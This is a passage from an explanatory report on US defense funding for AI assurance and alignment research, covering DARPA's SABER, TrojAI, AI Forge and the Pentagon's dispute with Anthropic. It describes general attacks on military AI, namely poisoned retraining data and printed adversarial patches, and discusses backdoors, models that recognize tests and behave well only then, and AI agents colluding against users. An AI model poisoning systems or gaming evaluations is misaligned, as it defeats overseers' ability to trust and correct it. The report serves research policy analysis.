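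The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) lost staff, and in August 2025 the department moved it under its research chief, which the Congressional Research Service called "an effective demotion." Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led the CDAO's predecessor, thought the military would take the move to mean that AI was not a priority. The CDAO said the move would speed up the use of AI across the department (CDAO, 2025), and supporters said it would also bring research closer to the battlefield. The move might also help assurance researchers find users for their methods.

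A February 2025 organization chart released by CDAO (2025) shows a deputy for acquisition and assurance and a separate unit for responsible AI. The acting deputy for acquisition and assurance was among several senior officials who left in 2025, and DefenseScoop reported that the office had not publicly named replacements. According to another DefenseScoop article, budget documents state that the chief technology officer post "no longer exists."

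"Responsible AI" is the department's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. It overlaps with assurance because the division in charge is supposed to build trust through assessment, testing and monitoring, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026). Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the division had filled only three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026. CDAO officials thought they were unlikely to fill the others during the restructuring. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were unfinished, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026).

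Some of this has causes other than politics. The council that coordinates responsible AI across the department stopped meeting in late 2024, before Trump returned to office, and met again only in August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the department told GAO that, during the gap, they had run into problems that other council members might have helped them solve. The council still has no charter, so it could stop meeting again under any administration.

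GAO also surveyed 10 parts of the department about one AI system each. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs once it was in use, and four had not identified its operational risks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten systems are too few to represent the 378 or more that the department reports, but an assurance case would have to cover both of these basic points. Some obstacles had little to do with staffing. For example, an Air Force respondent said that companies did not reveal enough about the data and algorithms behind their models.

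The department accepted both of GAO's recommendations, which were to write a charter for the council and address the division's staffing needs. But its January 2026 AI strategy has different priorities. The strategy calls for an "AI first" force. It also extends the term "responsible AI", which had mainly described checks on the department's own systems, to mean using models without supplier rules that could limit lawful military uses. Such rules are the issue behind the department's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

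### Social science and university grants

In March 2025, the Defense Department announced that it was ending its social-science research. It canceled 91 studies, on subjects such as migration, climate change and social trends, and expected to save more than $30 million in the first year. The best-known loss was the Minerva Research Initiative, which Defense Secretary Robert Gates had started in 2008 to pay university researchers to study the causes of conflict and instability.

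Minerva shows that officials will cut a small defense research program when they dislike its subject. The $30 million was close to the roughly $20 million that DARPA's assurance programs with known budgets received in fiscal 2026, so their small size does not protect them. But the department's leaders saw climate and migration research as their opponents' priorities, while they have asked for more research on reliable AI. They could see studies of how soldiers trust or misuse AI as either kind of research, depending on how an applicant describes them.

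The administration also withheld grant money from particular universities during disputes over antisemitism, admissions and diversity policies, regardless of what the researchers were studying. In April 2025, the Defense Department sent Cornell more than 75 stop-work orders. Cornell said the affected research included work on cybersecurity. An agreement with the government restored its funding in November.

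According to Harvard's court filings, the Defense Department ended a DARPA grant of about $12 million for Harvard's work on detecting biological threats, although a DARPA official had called the team the program's top performer and warned that stopping would harm national security. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the government had acted illegally in ending Harvard's grants, and the government appealed. An AI assurance team at Harvard could have lost its funding in the same way. The DARPA program would have continued with its other teams, so a list of active programs would not have shown the loss.

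The department also tried to pay universities less for overhead, the shared costs of laboratories, buildings and administration. Suppose a project has $1 million in direct costs and the university's negotiated overhead rate is 55 percent. The department would normally pay another $550,000. Under the 15 percent cap announced in June 2025, it would pay $150,000, and the university would have to find the other $400,000 or do less research. Universities charge the same rate for most campus research, so the cap would also affect AI theory, even though it needs fewer laboratories than chemistry.

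University associations sued over the 15 percent cap on overhead rates for defense grants. A federal judge in Massachusetts blocked the cap within days and struck it down in October 2025. Congress also limited changes to overhead rates in its fiscal 2026 defense legislation. The administration had tried the same cap at the National Institutes of Health, the Energy Department and NSF. Researchers with defense grants were therefore no safer from the cap than those with civilian grants, and the courts protected both groups.

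### IARPA inside a shrinking parent

IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). In August 2025, ODNI's director at the time, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a plan to cut the office by more than 40 percent and save more than $700 million a year.

IARPA survived, and in 2026 it announced new AI efforts, began its BENGAL program on language models and looked for another program manager. These are good signs that it can still start research. It is unclear whether it can start as much as before, because its budget is secret and several of the new efforts use quicker methods that may involve less original research.

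IARPA's position looks weaker than DARPA's because the administration wants to shrink ODNI, the coordinating office IARPA depends on, while the president wants to increase the budget of the Defense Department, which includes DARPA. If ODNI shrank further, the agencies that use IARPA's results could take over some of its work, but much of that work would probably become more secret and more focused on immediate use.

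### Which functions were exposed

Independent testing proved the most vulnerable of these functions, probably because a critical report can delay a weapon that the secretary, a service and a contractor all want. The soldiers who benefit from the report may never hear of it. DARPA assurance programs rarely create this kind of conflict with their sponsors, because they aim to produce better methods in a few years and leave decisions about particular weapons to others.

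Political decisions put university grants at risk because of the institutions that held them, and social science research at risk because of its subject. Courts and settlements restored some of the university money, but the delay could still break up a research group. Technical assurance programs fared best, though there is little public evidence about them. SABER and CLARA both went ahead in this period.

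DARPA's programs may still suffer from what happened to the offices they work with. DARPA named the operational test office as a partner in SABER, its effort to attack military AI systems before an enemy does, and gave GARD's defensive technology to CDAO. If both offices lack the staff to use such results, DARPA's work could have much less effect on the systems soldiers use, even if DARPA keeps its assurance budget.

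## How open can defense-funded assurance research be?

Defense-funded assurance research can be as open as any other university science if it doesn't use real military systems. DARPA and IARPA have paid for public datasets, free software and papers that report failures. Once a project involves equipment that soldiers will use, the funder usually controls what the researchers publish and may bar foreigners from working on it. The Defense Department also checks professors' foreign ties, even for research that anyone can read, and it tightened those checks in 2026.

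### From open to secret

The policy that keeps campus research open dates from the Cold War. Officials feared that the Soviet bloc was collecting American technology, but a National Academy of Sciences study found that universities and open publication played only a minor part in the losses. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, then defined fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. If national security requires control over such research at a university, the funding agency has to classify it, and should decide whether to do so before making the award. Otherwise the agency may not restrict "the conduct or reporting" of the work unless a US statute provides for it.

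On paper, agencies can therefore only leave research open or classify it. A *Physics Today* editorial, *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, called NSDD-189 a milestone, while an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, warned that it contained a loophole. In practice, agencies have a lot of room to control unclassified results. Export-control laws still apply, and NSDD-189 protects only research that counts as fundamental, which at DARPA the government alone decides. An agency that wants to control a project's results can treat it as something other than fundamental research.

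The table shows the resulting degrees of restriction, using the imaginary patrol boat.

| Degree | What a researcher may publish | Whom a university may hire | The patrol boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research | Everything, without asking | Anyone the program's own rules allow | A failure monitor trained on public photographs of ships |
| Prepublication review | Results that the sponsor has seen or approved | Depends on the contract | The same monitor, trained on recordings from the Navy's test boat |
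| Export control | Nothing controlled without a license | Citizens and permanent residents, or others with a license | Specifications of the boat's military camera |
| Controlled unclassified information | Only what the agency releases | People who need it for government work, often only citizens and permanent residents | A list of the weather conditions in which the monitor fails |
| Classified work | Nothing until the government clears it | People with security clearances, almost always citizens | A hull pattern that makes boats already in service steer into other ships |

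These categories overlap, and a restriction on publishing can lead to one on hiring. Export-control law covers information as well as goods. If a professor in Ohio shows a controlled design to a student from India, the law treats this as an export to India. The results of fundamental research are exempt because the researchers intend to publish them. A university that lets a sponsor veto publication can lose the exemption, and may then need a license before some of its students can work on the project. The exemption also doesn't cover controlled material the sponsor supplies, such as the camera's specifications.

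Prepublication review can give the sponsor a few weeks to comment on a paper or the power to block it. DARPA states in its grant terms that it does not expect to restrict publication of fundamental research in any way. If a team proposes work that isn't fundamental research, DARPA either works with the team to change the project or makes restrictions a condition of the award. A company might lead a restricted project while a university subcontractor does fundamental research within it and publishes the results, but the lead applicant has to explain in advance which parts are fundamental and why.

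### Where the assurance programs fall

TrojAI was very open. IARPA's web page for the program links to its leaderboard, datasets, documentation and final report. TrojAI was far more open than DARPA's SABER, even though IARPA's budget is secret and DARPA's is mostly public. How open a funder is about its budget is therefore a poor guide to how open its research will be.

CLARA, DARPA's program on combining learning with automated reasoning, requires its main research teams to release their software as open source. Open release is especially useful in assurance because outsiders can run the software and check the proofs instead of relying on the team's account of them.

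SABER, which attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses, is much more restricted. Teams need DARPA's permission to publish any information about the program or its results. DARPA's call gives two possible reasons: fundamental research may not be able to meet the program's goals, or the work is likely to reveal how critical military systems perform. Foreign organizations and individuals can't take part. A lead contractor needs at least three managers who are US citizens with Secret clearances, and a plan to have enough secure sites within 90 days of the award. The guide that explains which SABER information is classified is also controlled, and DARPA sends it only to eligible organizations that ask.

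The public knows almost nothing about the most closed programs. HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* summarizes a budget line that includes a project for classified programs. The president requested $1,733 million for the whole line in fiscal 2026, but the summary gives no separate amount for the project, and public budget documents don't describe the programs. If some of them concern AI assurance, the estimate of several tens of millions of dollars for DARPA's assurance work that year is too low, and outside researchers can't judge what the extra money achieved.

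### Open results, restricted teams

AI Forge, the university program that DARPA and NSF announced in June 2026, favors open results but limits who can take part. It funds one-year projects on understanding, controlling and protecting AI systems, and requires all the work to be fundamental research. Teams should release what they make under a permissive open-source license, preferably Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use and modify the code, even commercially. They can choose a similar license if the government agrees. They must also disclose any older intellectual property they build on. In an early request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), DARPA told universities not to respond if they couldn't accept shared intellectual property.

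The rules for people depend on their immigration status:

| Person | May lead the project? | Other roles | Extra forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes | Any | None |
| Permanent resident | Yes | Any | Yes |
| Researcher on an H-1B work visa | No | Faculty researcher or technical lead | Yes |
| Other foreign student or postdoc | No | Researcher | Yes |

"Lead" here means being principal investigator or co-principal investigator. The extra forms are a written justification for each foreign participant and a DARPA visitor form, with two identity documents. A team can name someone in its first short application before that person is approved, but the person needs approval to take part in the next stage, in which selected teams present their ideas.

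An assistant professor on an H-1B visa could therefore have the idea, direct the technical work and write most of the code. But a colleague who is a citizen or permanent resident would have to be the principal investigator and spend at least 20 percent of their time on the project. The visa holder couldn't present the idea to the judges, since only principal and co-principal investigators may. These rules are still looser than DARPA's original plan, which would have barred temporary visa holders from every key research post.

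The restriction does little to keep the results from foreign governments, since anyone can download them. It might protect what the team sees but doesn't release, such as discussions with intelligence agencies or details of companies' unreleased models. DARPA may have other reasons, but it gives none in the program's published answers to applicants. The rule is also hard to reconcile with NSDD-189, which bars restrictions on the "conduct" of unclassified fundamental research. The government could reply that deciding who is eligible for funding is different from restricting research already under way.

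Each university may submit one application per round, on one challenge. If a university submits several, the reviewers read only the first that follows the rules. The limit is the same for all 129 participating institutions listed by the program, so Carnegie Mellon, with one of the country's largest groups of AI researchers, gets as many applications as Central Connecticut State University. This gives smaller universities a better chance and keeps the number of applications manageable. However, administrators at a large university have to choose one project before any outside expert has compared them. Professors can partly avoid the limit by joining another university's team, which doesn't count against it. New rounds should open about every six months, and universities that lose can try again.

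National laboratories, federally funded research centers, University Affiliated Research Centers and nonacademic federal agencies can't join the teams, even as subcontractors. All four organizations that tested TrojAI's detectors belong to these groups. Excluding these groups reserves the money for universities, which otherwise get a fairly small part of DARPA's research budget. It also prevents the teams from including some of the people with the most experience testing AI for hidden flaws, although NIST is involved through its AI testing center.

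AI Forge's openness is still largely a promise. Its public page listed no active projects or published results, and its *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* already presents topics for a second round. The early request for information also asked universities whether they could handle controlled unclassified information and classified research. The current rules don't require either, but DARPA now has a list of the universities that could do more restricted work if it wanted them to.

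### What the limits cost

These restrictions matter more in AI than in many other fields. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38 percent of the top AI researchers working at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, and 37 percent in the United States. But a first degree doesn't determine citizenship, and many of the 63 percent who earned theirs abroad have since become citizens or permanent residents, so the share who couldn't lead an AI Forge project must be well below that. Students are more likely to be affected, since temporary visa holders earn more than half of US doctorates in computer science, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' surveys of new graduates.

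AI Forge's restrictions mostly mean paperwork, some delay, and lost credit for researchers who can't be named as leaders. The lost credit may be the most serious of these for a young professor, because universities count grants when they decide on tenure. SABER's restrictions exclude people completely, so a professor whose five doctoral students all hold temporary visas would have to recruit a new group to take part. Most professors in that position would probably choose a different subject, so the military gets its tests from a smaller pool of people, and fewer students learn to do this kind of work.

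The restrictions may also influence which problems researchers choose. Someone who needs to publish and can't be sure of getting permission has good reason to study a public image classifier instead of a military vehicle. That keeps the research open, but it can leave companies to study the questions that matter most to the military.

### Checks on foreign ties

The Defense Department checks the foreign ties of the key people on every fundamental research award, separately from any citizenship rules. The checks cover jobs, funding, patents and collaborators, mainly in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A Chinese citizen with US permanent residence and no recent links to China may therefore pass easily, while an American-born professor with such ties may not. A university can challenge a rejection, and the department's research office then mediates.

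The department has had a common system for these checks since June 2023, and made it stricter in 2026. In January, the Department of War announced a ban on fundamental research grants to companies on its list of Chinese military companies. It also planned a shared collection of risk reviews, and automated vetting and continuous monitoring where feasible. The department issued new rules on March 9, due to take effect within 60 days. Northwestern University told its researchers in *Department of War Issues Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* that the changes were more substantial than those in earlier versions.

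The new rules in the Department of War (2026) matrix name 13 government lists of prohibited organizations. A university can't use defense money for fundamental research that involves collaborating with a listed organization or using its equipment. A robotics group that owns drones from a listed manufacturer would have to use other drones on a defense project. The fiscal 2026 defense authorization act also bars collaboration with certain listed academic institutions, though a senior official can waive that ban for a particular award.

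The department treats coauthorship more mildly. If a professor wrote a paper in the past five years with someone at a listed organization, the department requires steps to reduce the risk but should not reject the proposal for that reason alone. The requirement applies if the organization is on a list at the time of the review. A 2023 paper that broke no rule when it appeared may therefore trigger it if the government added the coauthor's university to a list in 2026. The department's rules describe international collaboration as important for fundamental research, but a cautious professor might avoid it because nobody can predict which universities the government will list next.

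The Department of War ordered 30 universities to audit their links with listed foreign organizations and report by August 31, 2026. They had to end problematic partnerships and take other steps to remain eligible for federal research funding. The audits covered whole institutions, so an assurance researcher with no foreign partners could lose funding because of the partnerships of a colleague in another department.

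The department has had too few people to apply such rules carefully. Sternstein (2026) reports in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* that the department's inspector general found two overseers were not enough to vet 27,000 research awards, and that the department plans to have software screen academics. Critics worry that software will struggle to distinguish a spy from someone such as a Chinese professor who publishes AI safety studies. David Cattler, who until September 2025 ran the agency that screens people for security clearances, said that such tools were very useful for finding patterns but that human analysts should assess context and intent.

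TrojAI's detectors faced much the same difficulty. Suppose 27 of the 27,000 awards involve a real problem, and the software catches 90 percent of these while wrongly flagging 5 percent of the rest. It would find about 24 real cases and raise about 1,350 false alarms. Two people could not examine all of those closely. They might trust the software, which would hurt innocent researchers, or ignore it, which would let real cases through. Some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and later dropped nearly all the charges.

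### The case for secrecy

Some assurance results could help an enemy. Suppose a SABER team finds a printed pattern that makes a military vehicle slow to a crawl. If the team publishes the pattern, anyone with a good printer can use it. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks and send the repair to its customers, but the army may have to retrain the vehicle's model, test it again and update vehicles in the field. The pattern could also work against other systems, because an attack on one model often works on others.

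Secrecy gives time to repair a weakness but doesn't remove it. If an enemy had a hypothetical 20 percent chance each year of finding the same pattern independently, its chance of finding it within three years would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Secrecy therefore makes sense only if someone is working on a fix. SABER's call is for better attacks, not repairs, so the argument for keeping its results secret depends on what other parts of the Defense Department do with them.

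The level of detail kept secret also matters. DARPA's public call for SABER describes several possible attacks. One is to corrupt the data used to retrain a vehicle's model, so that the model fails in a particular environment but still performs well on test ranges. Another is to print patches on glare-resistant material so that they work better outdoors. DARPA evidently considers such general ideas safe to publish, but a patch's exact pattern and the vehicle it defeats are far more useful to an attacker.

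The other good argument for restrictions is that some tests require access to real systems. In SABER's call, DARPA argues that published attacks, which usually give the attacker full control of the model's input, show only the maximum harm an attack could do. A university team can't determine from a public dataset how much of that harm an attacker could do in the field. A secret test on a real vehicle may well provide better evidence about that vehicle than an open test on an unrealistic substitute.

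But far fewer people can check that evidence. Outside researchers could expose the weak early defenses against adversarial attacks because the designers had published enough detail. A flawed defense in a classified program might survive much longer, especially if everyone allowed to test it works for the same sponsor.

### Failures that nobody reports

TrojAI shows the value of publishing failures. Its final report covers what didn't work as well as what did, so anyone who plans to use its methods on a language model can learn their limits without repeating years of expensive research.

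Secrecy can bias the published record toward successes. Suppose ten teams test ten defenses on military vehicles, and seven fail. If the government clears only the three successes for publication, readers won't learn about the seven failures. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a success helps recruit partners and defend a budget, while a failure may reveal a weakness in a vehicle that the army still uses. Other agencies may then pay to test some of the seven failed defenses again. There is no public evidence of how often this happens in assurance research, and secrecy would make such evidence hard to collect.

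Withholding results can also deprive the public of good news. SABER might find that attacks that look alarming in the laboratory rarely work on a moving vehicle with several sensors. That would matter to civilian carmakers and their regulators, who worry about similar attacks. But DARPA might have a reason to withhold the finding, because an enemy could use it to rule out ineffective attacks.

SABER's government team is supposed to compile its methods and lessons for wider distribution, but the stated purpose is to help move the technology into use, which suggests a mainly military audience. DARPA could publish the number of trials, how much each type of attack slowed the vehicle, and what access the attackers had, while withholding the patterns that worked. DARPA does not commit to publishing any of this in its call for proposals.

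## Do defense funders support work on alignment?

Defense funders have begun to support work on alignment, mainly through AI Forge, a new university program from DARPA and NSF. Its research agenda includes problems that alignment researchers consider central, such as models that learn the wrong goal or behave differently when they recognize a test. But the agenda focuses on getting AI systems to do what a military operator wants, quickly and under attack, and hardly covers what a system should do when the operator is wrong. No awards seem to be public yet, so most of this support is still only planned.

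### How AI Forge works

DARPA leads AI Forge with NSF as co-lead, and the government's civilian AI testing center, CAISI, works closely with both. President Trump's AI Action Plan called for a program of this kind in July 2025. The program's agenda came largely from a workshop in January 2026, where eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies agreed on the problems to study. DARPA does not name the companies in the agenda or list universities among the participants, although university researchers will do the work.

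On June 1, DARPA published the agenda and asked universities what they could contribute. It received nearly 130 responses, which it took as proof of "urgent, nationwide demand." The responses show interest but not necessarily urgency, since a university had little to lose by sending a few pages to a possible funder.

The program looks more like a start-up competition than NSF's usual peer review. A nonprofit, Riverside Research, administers it, collecting applications and negotiating contracts. Selected teams pitch their ideas, and a governing council then chooses the winners. Each winning team has 12 months to do its research and then demonstrates the results to the council.

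In its request to universities, DARPA advertised projects of $750,000 to $3 million "or higher," with several awards a year. The first round capped projects at $1.5 million each, including overhead but not computing, according to AI Forge. At 55 percent overhead, that leaves about $970,000 for salaries, students and other direct costs. Six such awards a year would cost $9 million, nearly half of the roughly $20 million that DARPA's assurance programs with known budgets received in fiscal 2026. Even a small AI Forge could therefore noticeably enlarge the field.

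In *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026), DARPA's program manager, Matthew Marge, describes what each partner gives and receives. The AI companies provide computing and credits for using their models. In return they get intellectual property, early software, a pool of possible recruits and DARPA's help with clearances for secure facilities. Defense and intelligence agencies supply realistic data and problems, and they get demonstrations and prototypes. Marge argues for the program on the grounds that universities have broad interests but little computing power, companies have plenty of computing power but narrow interests, and the market won't close the gap by itself.

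The exchange could give academics access to models they can't afford to use heavily, but credits normally buy only a model's answers, not access to its internals. A team that wants to study the internals of a leading model would need a company to grant that access, or would have to study an openly available model instead.

The first round has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*, but no winners seem to be public as of early December 2026.

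### What the agenda asks for

In the June agenda, DARPA sets out 15 challenges, five each on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness.

The first interpretability challenge is to find causes instead of correlations. Suppose the imaginary patrol boat's network labels a fishing boat correctly, and researchers notice that an internal feature that responds to masts is active. That does not prove the network relies on the mast. If they switch the feature off and the label changes to "open water," they have much better evidence that it does, and a reason to worry that the network may miss fishing boats without masts. DARPA wants tests of this kind to predict how a model will behave under stress.

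The second challenge concerns failures that develop over many steps in models whose internals investigators can't see. The Defense Department will often lack that access because it uses many commercial models. Suppose an AI agent that plans deliveries sends fuel to the wrong port at step 200 because it read an outdated map at step 12. Investigators could replay the run with a correct map and see whether the failure disappears. But a 200-step run has 200 single steps and 19,900 pairs of steps that they could change, so they need a way to narrow the search.

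The other three interpretability challenges are about scale. One is to produce explanations automatically without fluent but false ones, which could make people trust a system too much. Another is to trace how an agent forms goals, makes plans, uses tools and updates its memory. The last is to evaluate AI systems' scientific work when it is beyond the expertise of the people checking it, partly by using other AI systems as judges and testing whether those judges are reliable.

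The first robustness challenge also concerns hidden backdoors, the subject of IARPA's TrojAI program, but approaches them differently. DARPA assumes that nobody can check all the data used to train a large model and that a tiny number of altered files can plant a backdoor, so it asks for ways to limit their effect. One known approach is to split the data into 50 parts, train a separate model on each, and let the models vote. Suppose 45 vote for "fishing boat" and 5 for "open water." An attacker who altered ten files could have influenced at most ten models, so "fishing boat" would have won with at least 35 votes even without the attack. This guarantee doesn't depend on finding the altered files. But training 50 large language models to get one answer is far too expensive, so researchers need a cheaper method.

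Another robustness challenge addresses GARD's main weakness, its reliance on published attacks. DARPA now wants defenses that hold up against AI attackers that probe a system, learn from its responses and try again. The remaining challenges concern groups of AI agents in which an enemy controls some members, systems that keep learning while in use, and robustness measurements good enough to support certification.

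The control challenges are about keeping AI systems within limits that people set, correcting them when they go wrong, and collecting evidence that both will work.

### Alignment problems in the agenda

DARPA names two ways in which a system can end up with the wrong goal. In goal misspecification, the goal that developers train into a system fails to capture what they want. The patrol boat that herds fishing crews off their grounds to finish sooner is an example. In goal misgeneralization, the system learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not elsewhere. If the exit from every training harbor was to the north, the boat might learn to go north instead of leaving the harbor. In a harbor that opens to the south, it would still avoid obstacles but would head away from the exit.

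DARPA defines goal misgeneralization as a learned capability failing badly in a new situation, which could include a boat whose sensors work poorly in fog. Alignment researchers use the term more narrowly, for a system that remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. Under DARPA's definition, a team could therefore work on ordinary reliability without studying goals at all.

Under the agenda, researchers should also assume that an agent's learned goals may differ from its operator's. They should test for deception and "goal drift," a gradual change in what a system pursues, and design tests that a model can't game by recognizing that it is being tested.

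A model that recognizes tests can look much safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves on 5 percent of real tasks but never on tests it recognizes, and it recognizes 90 percent of tests. In 1,000 tests, it will misbehave on about 5 percent of the 100 or so it doesn't recognize. The testers will see about five failures and estimate a failure rate of 0.5 percent, a tenth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind will narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

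These are real alignment problems, and DARPA states them more directly than in its earlier assurance programs. TrojAI's test teams briefly tried and failed to produce an agent that behaved well only while someone was watching. AI Forge includes such behavior in its research agenda. DARPA also writes of "laying the essential groundwork" for human control over more capable future systems.

The second round's agenda has nine challenges and adds a fourth area, AI assurance, according to AI Forge. One new control challenge is about AI systems that do research and run experiments by themselves. This is close to a major concern in alignment, since such systems could help build their own successors.

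CAISI's official duties are narrower than AI Forge's agenda. The center, which has been renamed again, focuses on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its listed duties include looking for backdoors and other covert behavior in adversaries' systems, but not for hidden aims in American ones. But the center's research blog covers AI agents that cheat on evaluations, so its staff evidently study some of these problems.

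### What the military mission changes

The agenda defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent," and the human is usually an operator. Suppose the patrol boat's operator orders it to approach a vessel that might be a ferry. If the boat's model is unsure, DARPA wants it to stop and ask. If the model is certain that the vessel is a ferry full of passengers and the operator repeats the order, the agenda offers no guidance. A model that obeys would seem to count as a success by the agenda's standard.

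Speed is another requirement. DARPA expects systems to act "at a pace that exceeds traditional human oversight." If an agent takes ten actions a second and a person needs 20 seconds to check one, the person can check one action in 200. The agency therefore wants automatic safeguards that do not slow the mission down. Alignment researchers also want safeguards with little overhead, because people tend to switch off those with a lot. But many of them would accept a slower system if it were safer, whereas DARPA mostly treats speed as fixed, though it acknowledges a trade-off between security and performance in one challenge.

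DARPA favors letting systems keep learning during use. It writes that "the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks," because periodically retraining a model is often too slow in a war. It presents no evidence for this judgment, and continual learning makes assurance considerably harder. Suppose the patrol boat passes 300 test encounters on Monday and then learns from its patrols until Friday. The trial supported a claim about Monday's network, but the boat now runs a different one. An enemy could have fed it misleading data in the meantime, which is the danger DARPA's challenge concentrates on. The boat could also have changed without any enemy. If fishing crews always moved out of its way that week, it may have learned to expect this from everyone.

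### What is missing from the agenda

The table lists questions about alignment that the June agenda leaves out, along with the closest thing it contains.

| Question | Closest part of the agenda | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| When should a system refuse an order? | A model should ask for help when it is unsure or its instructions change | Orders that are clear but unlawful or harmful |
| Whose interests count besides the operator's? | Systems should protect privacy and serve US national security | Civilians and others whom the system affects |
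| Could AI systems work together against their users? | Groups of agents should withstand members that an enemy has subverted | Collusion that no enemy caused |
| Could opposing AI systems escalate a conflict? | Defenses should withstand automated attackers | Effects on the conflict as a whole |
| When is a system too dangerous to use? | Tests should support decisions about certification and deployment | A level of risk that would rule out use |

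The agenda partly covers a few other questions. It addresses how to supervise systems that surpass people, a central problem in alignment, but mainly for scientific work. DARPA also asks whether researchers can trace strange behavior to a particular part of training, which could help explain how bad goals arise.

Some of the omissions are reasonable. A technical program can't settle how much risk the country should accept, and military law already has rules about unlawful orders. But an AI system, like a person, would have to recognize an unlawful order before refusing it. It is technically hard to build a model that can do this reliably when an enemy may be feeding it false information about what is lawful, and this problem would fit AI Forge well. The agency plans to update the agenda every six months, so it could still add the problem.

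### The dispute with Anthropic

While DARPA was preparing AI Forge, the Defense Department was fighting with Anthropic, the leading AI company that makes the Claude models, over who decides what a model may do. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarizes a court opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused.

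The department held that the law, not a supplier, should limit what the military does with a tool it has bought. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) quotes Hegseth as writing that the military would never be "held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech." Anthropic wanted to keep working with the department but insisted on its two limits. Amodei argued that current models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, a claim about assurance as much as ethics.

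On February 27, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for the military's classified networks. OpenAI had sought similar protections and later had to amend its agreement. Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted the rushed deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy." Scientific American reported that OpenAI first accepted the department's demand for flexibility, then added limits on surveillance after criticism from its staff and the public.

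The department could not replace Claude immediately. In mid-March, its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the department would need more than a month to start moving away from the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had issued two designations under different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a legal brief. The courts reached opposite results:

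| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| First decision | Blocked one designation in March | Declined in April to pause the other |
| Main ruling | Struck it down on August 27 | Upheld it on September 25, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Reasoning | The government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights | The department had "ample support" for finding a security risk |

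In the California case, Judge Rita Lin wrote that officials could not treat national security as a "blank check" for punishing the government's critics. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that she also noted the department had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which would be odd if officials feared sabotage. Axios expected the government to appeal.

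The ruling in Washington lets the department keep Claude out of its information systems, including those that contractors run. By early October, the department had reportedly stopped using Anthropic's products. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the company was considering its options. No later ruling seems to have changed the situation by early December.

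### The department as a customer

Hegseth's demand for "any lawful use" terms was part of a broader push for speed. In the department's January 2026 AI strategy, he called for the military to have the newest models within 30 days of their public release. He also wrote that moving too slowly carries greater risks than "imperfect alignment." That phrase may refer to the behavior of models or merely to agreement among the department's offices. Either way, he was telling officials to accept more risk in order to move faster.

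Thirty days is very little time for assurance. A team might be able to run tests like those in the department's AI testing manual on an office assistant that drafts memos. It could hardly do so for a system that helps choose targets, unless most of the evidence carried over from the previous model. AI Forge includes research on comparing one version of a model with the next, which would be particularly useful to a customer with this deadline.

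The department does worry about some dangerous models. In June, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said companies must be "careful and thoughtful" about models that others could turn into cyber weapons (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). So officials want suppliers to limit what outsiders can do with a model, but not what the department can do with it. These positions are consistent if the main danger comes from an enemy, but alignment researchers also worry about dangers from the model itself and from its legitimate users.

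If the department accepted limits on surveillance in OpenAI's amended agreement, it may have objected less to Anthropic's limits than to the company's insistence on enforcing them or its public criticism. The two companies' terms may also differ in legally important ways.

None of this is direct evidence about DARPA. The dispute was over permitted uses of a commercial product, and neither court decided whether Claude was reliable. Three months after Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk, DARPA published an agenda that discusses misalignment, so the dispute does not seem to have made the subject off-limits for research.

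It could still affect AI Forge indirectly, because the program relies on AI companies for models and computing. It is unclear whether Anthropic attended the January workshop, or whether a university team could use Claude in an AI Forge project. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which Stanley leads, co-sponsors the program and was responsible for replacing Anthropic's tools.

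### Should alignment researchers take the money?

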